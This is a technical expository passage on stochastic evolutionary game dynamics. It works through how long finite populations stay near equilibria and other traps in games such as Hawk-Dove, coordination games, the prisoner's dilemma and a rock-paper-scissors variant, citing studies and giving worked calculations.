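The landscape also depends on how the probability of a mistake changes along the way. Under best response with mutations at ε = 0.1, an agent at all-B picks A by mistake 5 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent under logit choice at β = 5. Despite making more mistakes at the start, best-response agents stay much longer in large populations, because their climb is 0.396 per agent, against 0.227 for logit agents. Their mistake rate remains at 5 percent all the way to the threshold, whereas logit agents choose A more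 often as its payoff catches up. When a quarter of the population plays A, a revising logit agent picks it 22 percent of the time. Sandholm compares an escape under logit choice to a swim against a current of varying strength.

### The trap is not the strict equilibrium

All-B is a strict equilibrium, but the population doesn't stay there. With 50 agents, someone picks A after 149 revisions on average, or about three units of time. The first A player appears sooner in larger populations because they have more revisions per unit of time, but the time to leave the equilibrium's basin grows exponentially with N.

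The valley around the logit rest point at 0.0075 holds the population. In a population of 10,000, about 75 agents play A at any moment, though which agents they are changes over time. In a small population, all-B can still be the most common single state. Before it escapes, a population of 50 spends about 70 percent of its time in all-B, and a population of 100 spends about half.

Measuring the climb from the strict equilibrium, where S = 0, gives an exponent of 0.220 per agent instead of 0.227. The resulting error in the escape time is a factor of two for 100 agents and about 1,200 for 1,000 agents.

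### Small changes in the payoffs

The payoffs 2x and 1 − x include each agent among its own possible opponents. Corrections for this are of order 1/N, but they apply at each of the roughly N/4 steps to the boundary, so they can add up. Escudero and Kamenev show that terms of this order change the prefactor but not the exponent. In one of their examples, omitting such terms can make the prefactor wrong by an arbitrarily large factor.

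The size of the correction depends on how the agents compare payoffs. If each revising agent calculates what A and B would earn against the other N − 1 agents, then at β = 5 the wait in a large population is a fifth shorter than the formula gives, as if the population had one fewer member.

If the agent instead compares the current average payoffs of A players and B players, A looks slightly worse than it is, because each A player has one fewer A opponent than a B player would have after switching. The wait becomes nearly eight times as long. Sandholm and Staudigl (2015), in *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, call this comparison "simple" and the earlier one "clever". Their results concern exponential rates, so they are the same for both.

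### A tempting approximation

A common shortcut replaces the chain by a diffusion, a continuous random motion with the same average drift and the same variance. The diffusion also has a landscape, but with slope

2(q − p)/(q + p) in place of ln(q/p).

The two slopes are close when q and p are nearly equal. Otherwise the diffusion approximation's slope is flatter, so its predicted escape time is too short. The approximation works well for ordinary fluctuations near an attractor, where the drift is small, but an escape has to leave that area and cross a region where the drift may be strong.

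In the running game at β = 5, a step down is almost four times as likely as a step up when 7 percent of the population plays A. The diffusion gives a climb of 0.207 per agent instead of 0.227, which makes the exponential factor about eight times too small for 100 agents and roughly a billion times too small for 1,000. Doering and colleagues found a similar error in an epidemic model, where the diffusion's extinction time for a population of 1,000 was about ten million times too short. They also show that adjusting the drift and variance cannot fix the diffusion, because a version with the right landscape still gives the wrong prefactor.

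### A check against simulation

*Finite-size effects and switching times for Moran dynamics with mutation* (DeVille and Galiardi, 2015) compares both formulas with simulated escapes. In the Moran process, one individual reproduces at each step, with probability proportional to its payoff, and its offspring replaces a random individual. In the paper's version, the offspring sometimes mutates to the other strategy. The up and down probabilities differ from those of logit choice, but the number of A players still changes by at most one per step, so the same theory applies.

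In one game, two A players who meet get 4 each and two B players get 2 each. When an A meets a B, the A gets 1 and the B gets 3. Both strategies earn the same when the population is evenly split between them, and this even split separates two attractors when mutation is rare. At a mutation probability of 6 percent, A players make up about 17 percent of the population at the lower attractor and 71 percent at the upper one. The attractors move toward each other as mutation becomes more common, and at 8.3 percent the upper one merges with the even split.

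DeVille and Galiardi simulated 1,000 runs of a population of 1,000 and averaged the time to get from the lower attractor to the upper one. This time grows so fast as the mutation rate falls that they could not simulate rates below 6 percent. At 6 percent, both formulas' predictions lay within the 95 percent confidence interval of the simulated mean, but at rates closer to 8.3 percent both lay outside it.

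They attribute the failure to population size, since 1,000 individuals are too few there for the distribution to peak sharply around the attractors. A sign of this appears in the formula. As the upper attractor approaches the even split, the peak between the valleys flattens and |S″(b)| goes to zero, so the predicted time goes to infinity, though the actual time does not.

The simulations could not show which formula is right. Even at 6 percent mutation, a step down between the lower attractor and the even split is at most about 5 percent more likely than a step up. For 1,000 individuals, the two predicted times therefore differ by only about 0.1 percent, far less than the standard error of roughly 3 percent for an average over 1,000 exponentially distributed waits.

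The trap was also shallow, with a climb of about 0.01 per individual, which gives an exponential factor of around 22,000 for the whole population. With 1,000 agents, the running game at β = 5 would have a factor of e²²⁷, and an escape would take too long to simulate. The exact sum is the better check for deep traps, because a computer can evaluate it for any population it could simulate and many it could not.

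### Where the method stops

The derivation of the exact sum assumed that the states form a single row and that the population moves one step at a time. Many computer models let several agents revise at the same moment, so the population can jump over states. If agents come in pairs that always revise and switch together, for example, the population behaves like one with half as many members, and the exponent per agent halves. If jumps of different sizes can occur, comparing neighboring states no longer gives the stationary weights.

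Escudero and Kamenev show what replaces the logarithm in that case. If wᵣ(x) is the rate at which the number of A players changes by r, the slope of the landscape solves

Σ wᵣ(x) (exp(rS′(x)) − 1) = 0, summing over all jump sizes r.

If the only jumps are r = 1 and r = −1, the solution is again ln(q/p). With other jumps, one usually has to solve the equation numerically at each x, but the escape time is still a computable prefactor times an exponential in N. The formula covers switches between two populated states, but not extinction.

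A third strategy complicates the analysis more than larger jumps do. The states then fill a triangle instead of a line, and a population can leave a basin by many routes. Calculating the height of the climb out of the basin requires finding the most likely route, which in general means solving a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. The review *WKB theory of large deviations in stochastic populations* (2016) reports accurate escape times, including prefactors, for single well-mixed populations, but notes that for several interacting populations even the exponent usually has no explicit formula. Sandholm and Staudigl write that the technical demands of the large-population limit had limited earlier work on evolutionary games to two strategies.

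## Mixed equilibria that hold a population for exponential time

The valley of the landscape S can lie in the middle of the line of states as well as near an end. In Hawk-Dove it lies at the even split. Both strategies earn the same there, so the pull toward the valley arises only after someone switches. With one extra Hawk, Doves earn more, and later revisions tend to restore the balance.

A simpler game, with strategies A and B, has the same payoff difference as Hawk-Dove. Each agent earns 2 against an opponent playing the other strategy and 1 against an opponent playing the same one. If a share x plays A, then A earns 2 − x on average and B earns 1 + x, so A's advantage is 1 − 2x, the same as Hawk's over Dove when a share x plays Hawk. Results for this game therefore also hold for Hawk-Dove under any protocol that responds only to payoff differences.

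### The height of the climb

Suppose the revising agent observes a random member of the population and copies it with probability ½(1 + βΔ), where Δ is the other agent's average payoff minus its own. Unlike in logit choice, β enters linearly, and it cannot exceed 1 in this game without making some probabilities negative. The chances of a step up and a step down are

p(x) = x(1 − x) × ½[1 + β(1 − 2x)],

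q(x) = x(1 − x) × ½[1 − β(1 − 2x)].

At β = 0.5 with 25 A players among 100 agents, a B player who observes an A player copies it with probability 5/8, while an A player who observes a B player copies it with probability 3/8. Near the even split, the mean dynamic shrinks deviations at a rate of β/2, so at β = 0.5 they halve in about 2.8 units of time. The number of A players fluctuates randomly around 50 with a standard deviation of about seven.

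This is pure imitation, so Benaïm and Weibull's two conditions hold and the population must eventually fixate. To do so, it has to climb from the even split to one of the ends. The factor x(1 − x) cancels from the ratio of q to p, which leaves

S′(x) = ln[(1 − β(1 − 2x)) / (1 + β(1 − 2x))].

Integrating from the middle to either end gives the height of the climb per agent:

S(0) − S(½) = [(1 + β) ln(1 + β) + (1 − β) ln(1 − β)] / (2β).

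This exponential rate is close to β/2 for small β. It is 0.262 at β = 0.5 and ln 2 (about 0.693) at β = 1, where each additional agent roughly doubles the escape time.

The exit lies at the edge of the state space, where both p and q go to zero, so the prefactor differs from the one for crossing a smooth peak. Matching the bell curve around the even split to the few states next to each edge gives a mean fixation time, in units of N revisions, of

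T ≈ (2√(1 − β²)/β) × √(π/(2βN)) × exp(N × height).

For β = 0.5 and a start at the even split, the estimate compares with the exact sum as follows:

| N | Estimate | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 257 | 334 |
| 50 | 417,000 | 458,000 |
| 100 | 141 billion | 148 billion |

Excluding self-matching multiplies the payoff difference by N/(N − 1), which makes the wait in a large population about a third longer.

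### Which strategy wins

Antal and Scheuring derived the exact fixation time for the Moran process without mutation. In the game with payoffs 1, 2, 2, 1, this process has the same ratio of steps up to steps down as the imitation rule at β = 1/3, so the climb is 0.170 per agent.

They also found that, whatever the payoffs, a single A player's strategy takes the same average time to take over, if it does, as a single B player's. Reversing any path from a single A player to fixation of A gives a path from a single B player to fixation of B with the same number of steps. Reversal multiplies the probabilities of all such paths by the same factor, so the whole distribution of durations stays the same.

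A strategy can have a high chance of taking over a population even when the takeover takes exponentially long. In the Moran version of the 1, 2, 2, 1 game, a lone A player earns about twice as much as the B players around it. In a large population, its strategy has a one-half chance of surviving the first few replacements. If it survives, the population quickly reaches the even split and stays there for an exponential time, after which either strategy is equally likely to win. The lone A player's strategy therefore takes over in about a quarter of cases.

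With unequal payoffs, the two climbs differ in height, and the population almost always escapes over the lower one, which determines which strategy takes over. *Fixation in Evolutionary Games under Non-Vanishing Selection* (Mobilia and Assaf, 2009) calculates both climbs for intermediate selection strengths. It sets an individual's fitness to 1 − w + w × payoff, so payoffs have no effect at w = 0 and determine fitness entirely at w = 1. Earlier formulas covered only very small w or w = 1.

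Let a and b be A's payoffs against A and B, and c and d be B's payoffs against A and B. Both strategies do better when rare if c > a and b > d. When w is small but Nw is large, the two climbs per agent are

to all-A: w(c − a)² / [2(c − a + b − d)],

to all-B: w(b − d)² / [2(c − a + b − d)].

A lone B player's payoff is c − a higher than that of the A players around it. The larger this advantage, the less likely the last B players are to disappear by chance.

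In one of Mobilia and Assaf's examples, a = 0.1, b = c = 0.7 and d = 0.2, and the equilibrium has 45 percent A players. At w = 0.5, the barrier per agent is 0.079 to all-B and 0.117 to all-A. For 200 agents, their formula gives A only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of taking over, although the equilibrium is close to an even split. The starting shares hardly matter unless one strategy is very rare, because the population settles near the equilibrium long before it fixates. Under neutral drift, a strategy's chance of taking over equals its starting share. *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games* (2010) extends the method to general transition rates.

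A mixed equilibrium near an edge may hold a population for exponential time only if the population is very large. Antal and Scheuring varied a in a game with b = 4, c = 3 and d = 1. As a approaches 3, the equilibrium moves toward all-A, and the fixation time starts to grow exponentially only at larger population sizes. In small populations, fixation can be faster than under neutral drift. They also computed fixation times for about 50,000 random games at each population size from 2 to 100. Whenever a lone player of either strategy was more likely to take over than under neutral drift, fixation took at least as long as under neutral drift.

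### Fixation and mixing

If agents sometimes mutate, no strategy disappears for good, and the relevant wait is the mixing time, which is how long the distribution over states takes to get close to the stationary distribution. Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, compared the two waits for the imitation rule above. They simulated 100 agents with a mutation probability of 1/101, at which all states are about equally likely when payoffs have no effect. They measured the distance between two distributions as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and counted the population as mixed once this distance fell to 1/4.

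Raising β lengthens the fixation time and shortens the mixing time in the 1, 2, 2, 1 game, but it has the opposite effects in a coordination game that pays 2 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

| | Coexistence game (1, 2, 2, 1) | Coordination game (2, 1, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation without mutation | Slower as β rises, exponential in N | Faster as β rises, of order ln N |
| Mixing with mutation | Faster as β rises | Slower as β rises, exponential in N from a start near either end |

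Switching from one game to the other reverses the sign of the payoff difference, which turns the landscape upside down. In the coexistence game, the population descends to the middle, where the stationary distribution is concentrated, and has to climb to fixate. If it is at either end, mutation soon moves it away. In the coordination game, the population descends to an end, where it fixates. Half the stationary distribution lies on the other side of the middle, so a population near one end has to climb over the middle to mix.

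Without payoff effects, 100 agents who start at an even split take about 139 units of time to fixate. At β = 0.5 they take about 17 units in the coordination game and 148 billion in the coexistence game. Mixing in the coexistence game speeds up because the pull toward the middle gets stronger. With β = 0, only mutation moves the average share back toward one half, and deviations take 70 units to halve. At β = 0.5 they take 2.7. (Black and colleagues also plot β = 2, but there the rule gives negative copying probabilities near the ends.)

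For the coordination game, the mixing time follows from the mean time T that the population takes to cross from one side to the other. Both crossings are equally likely, so after a time t the population is still, or again, on its original side with probability

½(1 + e^(−2t/T)).

Within each side the distribution settles quickly, so the distance to the stationary distribution is ½e^(−2t/T). It falls to 1/4 at t = (T ln 2)/2, or about 0.35T. Mixing therefore has the same exponent as crossing. If mutation is rare enough to leave the landscape nearly unchanged, this exponent is the height already calculated for fixation in the coexistence game. Black and colleagues compare their asymptotic formula for T with a direct numerical solution and find good agreement except in small populations. (Their preprint prints the ratio inside the logarithm of S upside down.)

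Mixing is fast in the coexistence game only if mutations are common enough. At β = 0.5, a population of 100 that has fixated moves to the even split at a rate of about 33μ per unit of time, where μ is the mutation probability. It then stays near the even split for about 148 billion units before it fixates again. It therefore spends most of its time fixated only if μ is below about 2 × 10⁻¹³, and mixing is then slow too. The threshold is much higher for smaller populations because they fixate sooner.

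### A line of equilibria

The even split holds a population because any move away from it creates a payoff difference. A third strategy can remove this protection. Suppose some agents, called Nash players, choose between Hawk and Dove at random in every encounter, with the probabilities of the mixed equilibrium. *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers, 2026) studies a population of Hawks, Doves and Nash players.

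If the mixed equilibrium is fifty-fifty, all three types earn the same whenever there are as many Hawks as Doves, however many Nash players there are. These states form a line from a population of only Nash players to one that is half Hawks and half Doves.

A surplus of Hawks or Doves creates a payoff difference, so the mean dynamic quickly carries the population to the line, where the difference is zero. Random revisions push the population off the line, and the resulting payoff difference returns it, usually to a slightly different point. These small displacements add up to a drift along the line, which eliminates one of the types in a time of order N.

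The drift slightly favors the Nash players because the paths back to the line are curved. But its average effect and random fluctuations shrink at the same rate as N grows, so a larger population doesn't make the outcome more certain. When the three types start with equal shares, the Nash players take over in roughly half of all runs. In the other runs they disappear, leaving the Hawks and Doves in the trap described above, which lasts for a time exponential in N.

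The same split in time scales appears when the three types play Hawk with other probabilities, as long as some play it more often than in the mixed equilibrium and others less often. Two types on the same side of the equilibrium can replace each other without changing the overall frequency of Hawk, provided the number of the third type changes to compensate. One of the two therefore disappears in a time of order N. The remaining pair has one type on each side and lasts exponentially long, because neither can grow without making its own behavior less rewarding.

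Whether a mixed equilibrium holds a population for exponential time depends on which strategies are available. A single Nash player who enters an even mixture of Hawks and Doves has a chance of order 1/N of taking over the population. If mutations supply Nash players regularly, the mixture can end much sooner than it would with only Hawks and Doves. Nunn and colleagues find that the reverse invasion, by a few Hawks and Doves among Nash players, is much less likely in a large population.

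### Networks with hubs

In the models so far, any agent could meet any other. In *Metastability and Anomalous Fixation in Evolutionary Games on Scale-Free Networks*, Assaf and Mobilia (2012) placed the agents on a network where most have few neighbors and a small number, the hubs, have very many. The share of agents with k neighbors is proportional to k^(−ν), so a smaller ν means larger hubs. The agents play a snowdrift game, which has the same structure as Hawk-Dove, with cooperators in place of Doves and defectors in place of Hawks.

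At each step, the model draws a link at random. If the link joins a cooperator and a defector, one of them may reproduce, with a probability that depends on its payoff, and its offspring replaces the other. Agents with more links take part in more updates. Assaf and Mobilia assume weak selection and treat an agent's number of links as unrelated to its neighbors' numbers. They reduce the network's state to a single number, the share of cooperators, with each agent weighted by its number of links.

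Large hubs make this weighted share fluctuate as it would in a much smaller population. They also strengthen the pull toward coexistence, but not enough to compensate. For ν between 2 and 4, the logarithm of the fixation time grows more slowly than N:

| ν | Logarithm of the fixation time grows like | Factor from 1,000 to 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | N | 10 |
| 3.5 | N^(4/5) | 6.3 |
| 3 | √N ln N | 4.2 |
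| 2.5 | N^(1/3) | 2.2 |

If a population of 1,000 takes e¹⁰ units of time to fixate, one of 10,000 would take about e¹⁰⁰ on a network without large hubs but only about e²² on one with ν = 2.5. Times of the form exp(cN^α) with α < 1 are called stretched exponentials. They grow faster than any power of N but more slowly than e^(cN) for any positive c, so the coexistence state on such a network is not a quasi-equilibrium in N by the strict definition.

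Assaf and Mobilia's simulations with 400 to 4,000 agents agree with the predicted exponents. They rescaled the results by a constant for each strength of selection, so the comparison tests how the times grow with N but not their absolute size. The growth matched even though the simulated networks had correlations between neighbors' numbers of links, which the theory leaves out. Assaf and Mobilia report that other update rules gave stretched exponentials too.

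### Two populations

A mixed equilibrium can lose its attraction when the players belong to two separate populations. Suppose row players meet only column players in Hawk-Dove, and the row population has slightly more Hawks than the even split at the mixed equilibrium. Column players then do better as Doves, and as they switch to Dove, Hawk becomes more rewarding for row players, so the surplus of Hawks grows. Under most protocols, though not certain sampling rules, the mixed equilibrium is a saddle point, which attracts the pair of populations from some directions and repels it in others. The attractors are the two pure equilibria, with Hawks in one population and Doves in the other.

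Matching Pennies is a borderline case. One side wants to match the other's choice and the other side wants to differ, so a surplus of one choice in either population sets both cycling around the even split. *Quasi-stationary states of game-driven systems* uses these payoffs for two populations under a Moran process, in the Battle of the Sexes model mentioned earlier. The mean dynamic near the even split circles it with no inward pull to first order. The quasi-stationary distributions for populations of 100 and 200 have a crater at the even split, and the populations circle along its rim. They are therefore less likely to be at the equilibrium than at some distance from it, although their average position is exactly there.

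The study then makes two of the payoffs rise and fall periodically by half a unit. The mean dynamic hardly changes and follows a small cycle near the even split. But in finite populations, average extinction times become more than ten times shorter. The peaks of the quasi-stationary distribution now pass close to the edges during each cycle, so the populations repeatedly come close to losing a strategy. Averaging over time or over many runs hides this because the excursions in opposite directions cancel out.

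These results do not establish that lifetimes grow exponentially with N, because the study does not determine their growth rate. The argument for Hawk-Dove in a single population doesn't carry over directly, since the pull toward the even split vanishes to first order.

### Hawk-Dove in the laboratory

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested the contrast between one and two populations with students in eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10. Two Hawks who met earned 0 each, and two Doves earned 9 each. When a Hawk met a Dove, the Hawk earned 15 and the Dove earned 3. In the mixed equilibrium, two-thirds of the players are Hawks and everyone earns 5 on average.

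Each session had 20 periods of two minutes. The students could change their action at any moment and saw the effect on their payoffs immediately. In half of the periods, each student played against all the others. In the other half, the software divided them into two groups and matched each student only with members of the other group. The instructions mentioned both arrangements, but nobody told the students which one was in force or when it changed. The computer assigned starting actions at random in every period, so each period was a new test of the adjustment.

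With one population, play came close to the mixed equilibrium, even though everyone would have earned more if all had played Dove. With two populations, play moved clearly toward one of the pure equilibria, in which one group earns 15 and the other 3. The disadvantaged group had good reason to resist this outcome, so the movement toward it is stronger evidence for the theory. Earlier experiments gave weaker results. In one of Friedman's experiments, with 10 to 16 rounds per game, play in a single population came within two players of the mixed equilibrium in almost seven-eighths of cases, but within one player in less than a third.

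The experiment tests whether the mixed equilibrium attracts play, not whether escape from it takes exponentially long. Almost all the sessions were the same size, and each period lasted only two minutes. The students could also return to an unused action whenever they liked, so even a unanimous group could change its play, unlike a group of pure imitators. A test of escape times would have to vary the number of players and run long enough to observe departures from the equilibrium at each size.

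## Traps that are not Nash equilibria

At the even split in Hawk-Dove, nobody gains by switching. A population can also stay for exponential time in a state where many members would gain by switching, if their learning rule keeps leading the population back there. The prisoner's dilemma is a clear example because its only Nash equilibrium is universal defection.

### Trying each action a few times

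In the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + g and the cooperator gets −l, where g and l are positive. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so universal defection is a strict equilibrium.

*Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2021) studies agents who learn about payoffs only by experience. A revising agent tries each action k times, each time against a newly drawn opponent, and adopts the action with the higher total payoff.

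Take k = 2, with g and l both below 1. The agent's total from each test depends on how many of the two opponents cooperate:

| Cooperators met | Total from cooperating | Total from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2l | 0 |
| 1 | 1 − l | 1 + g |
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 2g |

Defecting does better in every row, but the agent may be comparing different rows because it meets different opponents in the two tests. Cooperating with one cooperator and one defector yields 1 − l, which beats the 0 from defecting against two defectors. Cooperating with two cooperators yields 2, which beats the 1 + g from defecting against one cooperator and one defector. So cooperation does better exactly when the agent meets more cooperators while testing cooperation than while testing defection.

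If a share x of the population cooperates, this happens with probability

W(x) = 2x(1 − x)³ + x²(1 − x²).

The first term is the chance of meeting one cooperator in the cooperation test and none in the other test. The second is the chance of meeting two in the cooperation test and fewer than two in the other. The mean dynamic is dx/dt = W(x) − x, where W(x) is the share of revising agents who choose to cooperate. This share is 15.6 percent at x = 0.1, so cooperation spreads, and 31 percent at x = 0.5, so it declines. W(x) equals x at x = 0.282, and the mean dynamic approaches this point from every mixed state.

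The cooperators there would earn more by defecting. With g = l = 0.5, defectors earn 0.42 on average and cooperators lose 0.08. But an agent that happened to meet more cooperators while cooperating cannot tell that the difference in its payoffs was due to luck.

Arigapudi and colleagues prove that when k is at least 2 and both g and l are below 1/(k − 1), the mean dynamic has a globally stable state with between 28 and 50 percent cooperation. The share is 33.2 percent for k = 3, 41.0 percent for k = 10 and 47.2 percent for k = 100, though the last case requires g and l below 1/99. With a single trial of each action (k = 1), cooperation earns more only if the agent meets a cooperator while cooperating and a defector while defecting. The mean dynamic is then dx/dt = −x², and cooperation dies out slowly, taking 98 units of time to fall from 50 percent to 1 percent.

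### How long the cooperation lasts

The theorem concerns a continuum of agents, so it gives no escape times for finite populations. However, W is continuous, so Benaïm and Weibull's bound applies, and we can infer from the attraction that a large population stays near 28 percent cooperation for a time exponential in N.

With only two actions, the birth-death formulas give the rate as well. The probabilities of a step up and a step down are (1 − x)W(x) and x(1 − W(x)). For k = 2, the climb from x = 0.282 to the edge at x = 0 is 0.1095 per agent. Matching the bell curve around the attractor to the few states next to the edge, as for fixation in Hawk-Dove, gives a mean time of

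T ≈ (9.7/√N) × exp(0.1095N).

Cooperation lasts about 330 units of time among 50 agents, 55,000 among 100 and 2 billion among 200.

The population ends in universal defection, which it cannot leave without mistakes, because nobody who tests cooperation meets a cooperator. If one agent cooperates by mistake, however, the number of cooperators is at first twice as likely to rise as to fall, since a revising agent has two chances to meet a cooperator while testing cooperation. There is then an even chance that cooperation spreads back to 28 percent of the population. A large population whose members occasionally make mistakes therefore spends most of its time away from universal defection, its only Nash equilibrium.

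The state that traps the population is not a Nash equilibrium, and the strict equilibrium repels the population, so strictness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trap.

### When strictness does protect

If l is above 1/(k − 1), meeting one cooperator is no longer enough to make cooperation look better. The agent has to meet at least two, which has probability of order ε² when a small share ε cooperates. Cooperators then disappear faster than new ones arise, so universal defection is an attractor.

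Arigapudi and colleagues extend this reasoning to other games. Any strict equilibrium of a symmetric game in which everyone plays the same action has a threshold k₀. When agents try each action k ≥ 2 times, the equilibrium is stable if and only if k ≥ k₀. In the running game, an agent who meets one A player while testing A gets a total of 2, whereas testing B against B players yields k. The totals tie at k = 2, and all-B is stable for k ≥ 3. If two A players got 5 each instead of 2, all-B would be unstable for k = 2, 3 and 4. In coordination games where three or more players must all match, a single A player cannot make a test of A succeed, so all-B is stable however few trials the agents make.

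Arigapudi and colleagues argue that people make two or three trials, because trying a bad action costs money and longer records are harder to compare. They point to 29 laboratory sessions that Mengel collected in 2018, with an average cooperation rate of 37 percent. The rule fits these sessions less closely than the average suggests. With two or three trials, it gives 24 to 33 percent cooperation when l is below 1/(k − 1) and none when l is above it. The median l in the sessions was 1, so in about half of them the rule gives no cooperation or makes it depend on how agents break ties. The rule does better on the pattern across games, since cooperation in the laboratory fell as l rose but did not depend on g.

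### Hawk-Dove between two populations

When Hawk-Dove players are drawn from two populations, standard dynamics lead away from the mixed equilibrium and toward a state where one population plays Hawk and the other plays Dove. *Stable Mixing in Hawk-Dove Games under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (2024) shows that agents who test each action a few times can instead settle in a mixed state.

Arigapudi and Heller (2025), in lecture slides of the same title, illustrate this with a game in which two Doves get 1 each and two Hawks get 0. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 1.4 and the Dove 0.6. Suppose k = 2, and nearly everyone in population 1 plays Hawk and nearly everyone in population 2 plays Dove, with a few deviators in each. An agent in population 1 who meets one deviating Hawk while testing Hawk gets a total of 1.4. Testing Dove against two Doves gives 2, so the agent adopts Dove.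 An agent in population 2 who meets one deviating Dove while testing Hawk also gets 1.4. Testing Dove against two Hawks gives only 1.2, so this agent adopts Hawk. In each population, the chance that a revising agent switches in this way is about twice the share of deviators in the other population. Deviators in each population produce deviators in the other faster than later revisions remove them, so both pure equilibria are unstable, although both are strict.

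If a share q of the other population plays Hawk, a revising agent adopts Hawk with probability

w(q) = (1 − q)² + 2q³(1 − q).

Both populations settle at 42.1 percent Hawks, where w(q) = q. The mixed Nash equilibrium has 40 percent Hawks. At 42.1 percent, Doves earn 0.83 on average and Hawks earn 0.81, so a Hawk would gain slightly by switching to Dove.

The slope of w explains why the mixture is stable. Suppose population 1 has slightly more Hawks than population 2. Each population's response to the other widens this difference at a rate of |w′(q)|, while revisions shrink it at a rate of 1, so its net growth rate under the mean dynamic is |w′(q)| − 1. Exact best repliers switch from all Hawk to all Dove at a single value of q, so their response is infinitely steep there and the difference grows. With two trials of each action, the slope at the rest point is −0.69, so the difference shrinks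 at a rate of 0.31.

More trials make the pure equilibria stable again, but they don't always remove the mixed trap. In another game from the slides, a Hawk gets 1.85 against a Dove, and the Dove gets 0.15. With k = 3, both pure equilibria are attractors, and so is a state with 62 percent Hawks in each population. The mixed Nash equilibrium has 85 percent Hawks. At 62 percent, the shares don't change even though Hawks earn 0.70 and Doves earn 0.47.

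These results are also for a continuum. Since w is continuous, the same inference as before implies that waiting times grow exponentially with the size of the two populations. The exponent is harder to find than in the prisoner's dilemma because the state now has two coordinates.

### A cycle that passes no equilibrium

A rule that reliably moves agents toward higher payoffs can also keep a population away from equilibrium. A better-reply path is a sequence of strategy changes in which one player moves at a time and each change raises that player's payoff. A game is weakly acyclic if such a path leads from every combination of strategies to a pure Nash equilibrium. *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (2011) notes that potential games and games solvable by eliminating dominated strategies are weakly acyclic, and that players who choose better replies at random are certain to reach a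 pure equilibrium eventually.

Arieli and Young (2016), in *Stochastic Learning Dynamics and Speed of Convergence in Population Games*, study games in which a large population fills each player's role. If each agent's choices are subject to independent shocks, the time to come close to a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with population size, even in games with very simple payoffs.

A version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy, Exit, shows how this can happen. Each row gives a strategy's payoff against the four possible opponents:

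| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Scissors | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exit | 2 | −6 | −6 | 1 |

The game is weakly acyclic because two players can always reach the strict equilibrium, in which both play Exit, through moves that each benefit the player making them. If both play Rock, one gains by switching to Exit, and the other then gains by following. If both play Paper or both play Scissors, one can switch to the strategy that beats the other's, and the loser can then copy the winner. This takes the pair from Paper to Scissors and from Scissors to Rock.

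Now suppose one large population plays this game, and revising agents choose the best reply. If many play Rock, revising agents choose Paper until Scissors becomes the better choice, then Scissors until Rock does, and so on. Because a loss lowers an agent's payoff by more than a win raises it, the population approaches a cycle rather than an even mixture of the three strategies. In this cycle, each strategy in turn peaks at 4/7 of the population, while the other two stand at 2/7 and 1/7. Successive peaks are ln 2 units of time apart, so the whole cycle takes about 2.1 units.

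When nobody plays Exit, it would earn 8r − 6, where r is the share playing Rock. Even at Rock's peak share of 4/7, Exit would earn only −1.43, while every other strategy always earns at least −1 on the cycle, so nobody has a reason to choose Exit. In a two-player match, a player can face an opponent who plays Rock for certain, but a member of the population never faces more than 57 percent Rock.

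Under logit choice with a high enough β, agents respond almost as sharply and there is an attractor close to this cycle, so escaping it takes a time exponential in N. The game has a mixed equilibrium with a third of the population on each of Rock, Paper and Scissors, but the cycle goes around it at a distance, so the population does not spend that time near another equilibrium.

### Shocks that reach everyone at once

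Under logit choice, agents make errors independently. For the share of Rock to rise far above its usual peak, many agents would have to err in the same direction at about the same time. If each of 100 revising agents picks Rock by mistake with probability 0.1, the probability that they all do is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. That probability can be 0.1 if the errors instead come from a single shock that changes how all the agents see the payoffs.

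Suppose such a shock makes Rock look best to everyone for a while. In a large population, the share of Rock rises from 1/7, its lowest point on the cycle, to 6/7 in ln 6 ≈ 1.8 units of time. Once the share passes 6/7, Exit is the best reply and remains so as agents adopt it. The time this takes doesn't depend on the population size. So if shocks that last this long arrive on average once every thousand units of time, the population reaches the equilibrium after a time of that order, whether it has a hundred members or a million.

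Arieli and Young prove more generally that in weakly acyclic games, the convergence time is bounded for all sufficiently large populations if common shocks make the players' responses sufficiently correlated. The bound depends on the number of strategies, the length of the better-reply paths, how much players can affect each other's payoffs, and how close to equilibrium the population has to come. In Arieli and Young (2011), a working paper with the same title, the bound is polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the required closeness, but exponential in the number of strategies.

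### Two learners and their samples

A similar trap can arise with only two agents, if each learns from samples of the other's behavior. *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (Galla, 2009) models two fixed players who meet repeatedly. Each player keeps a score for every strategy and plays each strategy with probability proportional to exp(β × score). After each batch of M rounds, both players multiply their old scores by 1 − λ, where λ is the rate of memory loss, and add the average payoff that each strategy would have earned over the batch.

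The batch size M plays the role of the population size. The observed frequencies of the opponent's choices differ from their underlying probabilities by noise of order 1/√M. This noise can be large in a small batch, but in a large batch it is small enough that learning is nearly deterministic.

Memory loss determines where the players settle. If a strategy's average payoff is u, its score stops growing at u/λ, where the amount added equals the amount forgotten. The players then choose as logit agents with rationality β/λ would. In Galla's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector gets 5 against a cooperator, who gets 0. With β = 0.5, players who forget nothing end up always defecting. Players defect 90 percent of the time at λ = 0.25, 77 percent at λ = 0.5 and 70 percent at λ = 0.75.

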